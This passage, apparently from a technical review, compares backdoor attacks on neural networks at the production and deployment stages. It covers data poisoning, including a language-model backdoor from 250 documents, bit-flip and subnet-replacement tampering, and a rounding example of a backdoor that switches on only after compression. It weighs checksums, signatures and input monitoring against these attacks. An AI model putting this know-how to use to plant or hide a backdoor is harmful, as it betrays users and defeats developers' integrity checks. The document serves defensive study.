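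The premise that **control over production is often impractical** for attackers holds better for some attacks than for others. Only 6.6% of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey said that outsiders could access their training data, which supports the premise. But a poisoner doesn't need control over production. Chen and colleagues' attacker adds a few dozen photographs without seeing the rest of the data, and Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to put a simple backdoor in a language model. The premise is stronger for complicated target behaviours, since Hu and colleagues' main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents. It is weak for pre-trained models, because anyone can publish one and nearly half of the practitioners in the survey fine-tuned models from third parties.

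Developers may catch a planted backdoor before release if it has a simple, fixed trigger, but detection is much less reliable for other backdoors. When Qi and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning to networks with a replaced path, both defences failed. A dishonest supplier could replace a path in the same way before publishing a network, and these two defences would presumably fail then too.

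**Ordinary users' devices are easier to reach.** Malware regularly infects them, and Qi and colleagues note that antivirus programs are likely to ignore changes to model files. One prepared path works for every copy of an architecture, so a virus could carry it from device to device without studying each model. Their demonstration on laboratory computers shows that a program with enough access can tamper with a model, but not how many devices store a model worth attacking or how often attackers would try.

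The premises are a better reason to protect deployed models than to worry less about attacks during model production. Web poisoning is of little use to an attacker who already has access to one device, but it remains an option for someone who can only publish text on the web and has no way to overwrite weights.

### Simpler uses of the same access

Someone who can change files on a device can usually also steal passwords, encrypt the owner's documents or replace the program that runs the model. In the badge example, an intruder with control of the door computer could open the door directly. GPUThor strengthens this objection for bit-flip attacks, because the same flips that could alter a weight can give the attacker control of the whole system.

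Even an attacker who only wants to damage a model has easier options than a backdoor. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) flip one bit in the code that runs the model, without changing its weights. The model then gives wrong answers on ordinary inputs. According to the paper, known defences miss this attack because they examine the model and not the code.

A backdoor still has advantages for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. After overwriting the model file, the attacker can delete the malicious program and the backdoor will remain. The backdoor also works if the device later loses its network connection, because the trigger arrives through the camera or microphone. A single wrong identification looks like an ordinary mistake, while an unexplained command to open the door might appear in a log.

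### Models on their developers' servers

Qi and colleagues wrote about models that run on users' own devices. Many people now use language models that run on the developer's servers, so their devices never receive the weights. Malicious software on such a device could change what the user types or sees, but it couldn't plant a backdoor in the model.

When a model runs on its developer's servers, an attacker would have to get into those servers to tamper with the deployed weights. The same kind of experts guard both the building of the model and its deployment, so the premise that deployed models are poorly protected no longer holds. A successful attack would also affect far more people, because many users share one set of weights.

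Users of a hosted model can't do much to protect themselves. In their survey *Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues point out that someone who can reach a model only through an online interface can't modify it, which rules out defences such as fine-pruning. Such a user also can't scan the weights or compute a checksum, and has to rely on the developer for these checks.

Open-weight models are closer to the situation Qi and colleagues describe. Many copies run on computers outside the developer's control, and an attacker can download the same weights to prepare an attack that requires knowing them. But subnet replacement has been tested on image classifiers, and Roy and colleagues leave bit-flip backdoors in language models to future work.

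### The stages compared

Attacks on a model's production and attacks on its deployed copies differ most in how many copies they affect. Suppose 100,000 devices run the same published model. An attack on its production with a 1% chance of success affects 1,000 devices on average, although it will affect either all of them or none. To be certain of affecting 1,000 devices, a virus that tampers with deployed copies would have to reach that many.

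| Where the attacker acts | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Copies affected | After the user reinstalls the model | Checks that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ability to add some examples | Often none about the model | Every copy trained on the data | Backdoor returns | Data filters; scans of the weights |
| Training run | Control of the run or its code | Depends on the attack; none about the weights for altered loss code | Every copy from that run | Backdoor returns | Code review; scans of the weights |
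| Published pre-trained model | Ability to publish a model that people use | The weights, and roughly what users will do with them | Every download, and models built on it if the backdoor survives fine-tuning | Backdoor returns if the source is the same | Scans; signatures, if someone altered another publisher's model |
| Model file on a device | Permission to write to the file | The architecture, for subnet replacement | One per device, unless a virus spreads | Backdoor disappears unless malicious software remains | Checksums and signatures; scans of that copy |
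| Weights in memory | A program on the same machine, and vulnerable memory | The weights and the memory's weak cells, for bit flips | One running copy, which may serve many users | Backdoor disappears as soon as the model reloads | Checks of the weights in memory; monitoring of inputs and accuracy |

Watching the inputs can help at every stage, because the attacker always has to present the trigger. Qi and colleagues found that STRIP could be effective against subnet replacement when the trigger was a fixed patch, but much less so when the trigger was more complex.

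### Checksums and signatures

A checksum for a model file works like the hashes that maintainers added to image collections. The publisher computes a hash of the file, and the user computes it again after downloading and compares the two. Changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. OneFlip lowers accuracy by only 0.06% on average, so an accuracy test would probably miss it, but comparing hashes would reveal the change if somebody had saved the altered weights to the file.

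A bare checksum has a weakness. An attacker who can replace the file on a website may also be able to replace the checksum next to it. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys:

1. The publisher computes h = hash(file).
2. The publisher signs h with a secret key and releases the signature with the file.
3. The user computes the hash of the downloaded file and checks it against the signature with the publisher's public key.

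The check succeeds only if the file is the one the publisher signed. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

However, a signature confirms only that users have the weights the developer released, not how those weights behave. If a developer trains a model on poisoned web pages and then signs it, the signed file contains the backdoor and still passes the check. The same applies if an insider tampers with the training run. A signed record of the data and training steps would help investigators trace a backdoor later, but it wouldn't show which pages were poisoned.

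Signatures can also fail after deployment. Qi and colleagues say that a file integrity check easily detects an overwritten model file, but they also demonstrate attacks that leave the file untouched and replace the weights as a program loads it. Rowhammer changes only the copy in memory. Roy and colleagues note that an auditor who reloads the model from disk gets a clean copy and loses the evidence. To find such changes, the operator would have to repeatedly compare the weights in memory with the signed file while the model is running. Software that already controls the machine might interfere with that comparison.

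Roy and colleagues suggest not storing weights in memory blocks known to be vulnerable. In their test, this reduced ROBBIN's success rate to the rate the trigger achieved on an unaltered network. But vulnerable blocks made up between 7.1% and 60.9% of the memory in the three modules, so avoiding all of them would leave most of the worst module unavailable for weights.

### Cases between the two stages

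The line between production and deployment depends partly on point of view. Suppose a developer publishes a clean model and someone else puts an altered copy on a mirror, a site that hosts copies of the files. The developer sees tampering with a finished model, while the user sees a model that had a backdoor before it went into use. The user can detect the change by checking the signature with the original developer's key. Signatures don't help if the user accepts one from the person who runs the mirror, or knowingly downloads a modified version, whose hash should differ from the original's even without a backdoor.

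Attackers can also induce hardware faults during training. Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) studied Rowhammer attacks on the internal values a network computes as it learns. These attacks can plant a backdoor without poisoned data or control of the training program. Li and colleagues note that a OneFlip attack near the end of training would become permanent when the developer saves the model. Although the method comes from research on deployed models, the backdoor would end up in the published file, and a signature on that file would protect the altered weights.

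Some attacks require tampering both before a model is released and after it is deployed. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attack by Dong and colleagues in which the attacker prepares and releases a model that behaves normally until a single bit is flipped on the user's machine. They call this a backdoor, but according to Li and colleagues the flip causes an error on only one chosen input. If so, the attack is closer to targeted poisoning, because it has no reusable trigger that works on other inputs.

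#### Compression

People often round a model's weights before running it to save memory. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, and an attacker who knows the rounding rule could choose weights for which these small changes add up.

Suppose a part of the network detects the trigger and passes a signal of 1 to the target label along 200 connections. Half of the connections have a weight of 0.451 and the other half −0.449. Before compression, they add almost nothing to the label's score:

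- 100 × 0.451 − 100 × 0.449 = 0.2

If the user then rounds the weights to one decimal place, the result is fifty times larger:

- 100 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.4 = 10

The trigger hardly affects the published model, but it could determine the compressed model's answer. Real compression usually rounds less coarsely, and a real attacker would also have to preserve the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The example shows only why a backdoor can be inactive before rounding and active afterwards.

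The backdoor does not yet work in the original file that the developer signs, so a test of that file might find nothing. A user who compresses the model activates the backdoor without knowing it. A scan should therefore cover the compressed version that will run. If a third party compresses the model, users also need that party's signature, because the compressed file no longer matches the original hash.

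#### Compilation

ImpNet, an attack by Clifford and colleagues, inserts a backdoor when a compiler translates the network into machine code. The original weights and architecture stay clean, so their signatures remain valid and scanning them does not reveal the backdoor.

Whether this counts as a production attack depends on who runs the compiler. If the developer compiles the model before release, every user receives the backdoor. If each user compiles it, the attack affects only those with the tampered compiler, and reinstalling the model doesn't help because the compiler inserts the backdoor again. These users could compare their compiled model with one from a trusted compiler if both compilers, when unaltered, produce identical code from the same input.
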